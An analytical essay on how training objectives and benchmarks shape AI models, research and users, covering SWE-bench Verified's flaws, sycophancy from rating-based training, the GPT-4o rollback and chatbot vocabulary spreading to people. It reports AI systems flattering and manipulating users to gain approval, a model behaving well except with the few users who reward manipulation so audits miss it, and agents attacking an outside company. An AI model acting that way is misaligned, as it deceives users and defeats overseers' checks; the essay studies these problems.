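SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and must write a repair that passes hidden tests. Companies featured their scores on it in almost every major release in 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI, which had helped create SWE-bench Verified, published an audit concluding that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well.

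The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%), or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. Some tests required one particular way of writing the repair, and others checked for features that the description never mentioned. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and could sometimes reproduce the original repair. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026.

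The two faults make each other worse. If a test accepts only a function with a certain name, a skilled programmer who has never seen the project will probably fail, while a model that has memorised the original fix will pass. Among the top-scoring models, a higher score could therefore reflect memorisation as easily as skill.

Neither flaw shows that SWE-bench redirected anybody's research. A badly written test only makes the measurement less accurate, and a model can see the answers by accident because the fixes are public. Training sets modelled on the benchmark are better evidence. *SWE-Gym* (2024) and *SWE-smith* (2025) both turn open-source projects into large collections of bugs to fix, with tests that check each attempt, and both were evaluated on SWE-bench. Without that benchmark, researchers might have worked on designing new software or explaining old code instead, though they might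 have chosen bug fixing anyway because it is useful and easy to check automatically.

Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, note that metrics guide broad research decisions as well as the fine-tuning of individual models. The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson make the boldest claim of this kind in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024). They use interviews and publication data to argue that benchmarks, which American government funders promoted from the late 1980s, helped AI research progress quickly but discouraged work outside the dominant approach. Their history is plausible but, like that of the law schools, it lacks a comparison case, since no second field of AI did without benchmarks, and deep learning also attracted researchers because it worked.

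### Why training on users' reactions can reward changing the users

A model can change people whatever its objective. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (De Unánue and Sobrino, 2026) gives the example of a prosecutor's office that uses a model to predict which cases are worth pursuing. The scores affect which witnesses the staff interview and what evidence they analyse, and so which cases turn out to be strong. The model isn't rewarded for changing the result. But when developers train a model on its users' reactions, it can get more reward by changing the users, which is a form of steering.

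Suppose, as an invented example, that users approve of 70% of a chatbot's honest answers but at first only 50% of its flattering ones. Each week that the chatbot flatters them, a tenth of the users who haven't yet acquired a taste for flattery do so, and from then on they approve of 90% of flattering answers. If the developer trains the chatbot on new users' reactions to single answers, honest answers get more approval. But after seven weeks of flattery, more than half of the users have acquired the taste, and users as a whole approve of flattering answers more often than honest ones. Average approval of flattery over half a year is about 76%, so a chatbot trained to maximise approval over that period would learn to flatter, and would change its users' tastes by doing so.

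Rewarding a system only for immediate reactions doesn't always remove its incentive to change its users. David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020), using simulations in which an outer process compared several copies of a learning system and kept the settings of the more successful ones. This process could reward a copy for changing its own future users, even when each copy learned only from immediate reward. A company would create the same incentive if it ran an honest and a flattering chatbot for half a year and kept the one with the better ratings. In the simulations, regularly swapping the copies between groups of users removed the incentive, because no copy then benefited from the changes it had made.

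It is harder still to say which changes are bad. People's new taste for flattery may be a loss by the standards they had in January, but it is a success by the standards they have in June. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Micah Carroll and colleagues examined eight ways to define a good objective when preferences can change, and found that each either allowed influence that seems undesirable or made the system too cautious. Ratings can't show which changes are bad, because the people who give them have already changed. The officials in Christiano's story have a similar problem, since they rely on crime reports that the system has already distorted.

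Later experiments tested whether language models would find such strategies. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a model on feedback from simulated users, and it learned to manipulate those who rewarded manipulation. Even when only 2% of users did so, the model learned to identify them and behave well with everyone else, so checking a sample of its conversations could easily have missed the problem. Because another language model played the users and the researchers decided which ones would reward manipulation, the study shows what a model can learn if such users exist, but not how many real people resemble them.

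Some evidence suggests that people reward flattery from chatbots and are affected by it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. A developer who optimised those ratings would be selecting for answers that discourage people from apologising. The experiments measured intentions just after a conversation, not whether the quarrels lasted longer.

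### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Within days, users were sharing conversations in which the model praised terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It added that user ratings sometimes favour more agreeable answers, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a small user trial. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because users in the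 trial seemed to like it.

OpenAI's account is valuable because the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its testers. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data, and OpenAI published no comparison that removed one change at a time. The case is good evidence that a new objective helped change the model. It provides almost no evidence about lasting changes in users, who had the update for only a few days.

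### Words that spread from chatbots

Effects on people are easiest to look for in language, because so much of it is on record. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), Dmitry Kobak and colleagues compared how often words appeared in more than 15 million biomedical abstracts with what earlier trends would predict. In 2024, "delves" appeared more than 20 times as often as expected. They estimated from the excess of such words that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of that year's abstracts.

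Most of this excess probably consists of words that chatbots wrote. It shows that scientists changed how they produce abstracts, but not that they adopted a new vocabulary themselves. Speech is better evidence of whether they did. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) that academic speakers on YouTube began to use "delve", "meticulous" and other words typical of ChatGPT more often soon after its release. Some may have been reading scripts that a chatbot had drafted. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025), by Bryce Anderson, Riley Galpin and Tom Juzek, avoids much of this problem by using unscripted podcasts. Words associated with AI became moderately more common after 2022, while their synonyms showed no consistent change. This makes a change of topic a less likely explanation, though some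 of the AI-associated words were already becoming more common.

People also change their writing when they learn which words chatbots overuse. Mingmeng Geng and Roberto Trotta report in *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) that "delve" became rarer in scientific abstracts soon after commentators pointed it out in early 2024, while "significant", which chatbots also favour but which is less noticeable, kept spreading. This resembles Hacking's looping effect, and it means that counts of well-known chatbot words will increasingly understate chatbots' influence.

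Any of this is an effect of a training *objective* only if the objective explains why chatbots overuse these words. Juzek and Zina Ward tested this in two papers. In the first, they found little sign that the model's design or its original training text was responsible, and some signs that preference training was, but their experiment with human raters was inconclusive. In the second, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), they imitated the rating process and found that people tended to prefer versions of a text with the overused words. Preference training is therefore a good explanation for part of the vocabulary, but companies keep their rating data private, so outsiders can't work out how large a part. The words might also have spread because chatbots repeat them to hundreds of millions of people, and any writer's habits would spread more widely with an audience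 that large.

### Would stronger optimisation change more?

An objective can affect people who have never used the model. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that when AI agents attacked an outside company, their main motive seemed to be an interest in how an evaluation was scored.

More optimisation usually changes a model more. Gao and colleagues' distance d grows with the number of answers to choose from, and in Singh and colleagues' experiment, training on more Arena data raised the win rate on Arena-style prompts. Neither result shows that effects on people grow in the same way, and those effects could even shrink. The GPT-4o update flattered people so crudely that OpenAI withdrew it within days, whereas a chatbot that flattered them slightly could stay in use for years. If influence builds up over time, moderate optimisation could change people more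 than extreme optimisation does, because people would have no reason to stop using the product.

A developer could test this by training several versions of one chatbot that differ only in how much weight the reward gives to users' ratings, and randomly assigning people to them for some months. Researchers would need to record outcomes the chatbot wasn't trained to improve, such as whether people made up after quarrels, how accurate their beliefs were and how they wrote without help. Everyone would then switch to the same version, and researchers would measure the same outcomes again some months later to distinguish habits from passing reactions. Another group could use a version optimised equally hard for a different objective, such as whether users still found an answer helpful a week later. Comparing that group with the others would separate the effect of the objective from that of how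 strongly the chatbot was optimised. The trial would need to stop early if the more flattering versions were harming people.

Developers' research is harder to assign at random, but the retirement of a benchmark offers a natural experiment. If SWE-bench had redirected research, companies that stopped reporting its scores should have shifted some of their training from short repairs with automatic tests to programming work that the benchmark never covered. Outsiders could check this by tracking the scores of those companies' models on both kinds of work, using new problems that no developer had seen. Records of what the companies spent on training data would be a more direct measure, since a model can improve at a task that its developers weren't targeting.
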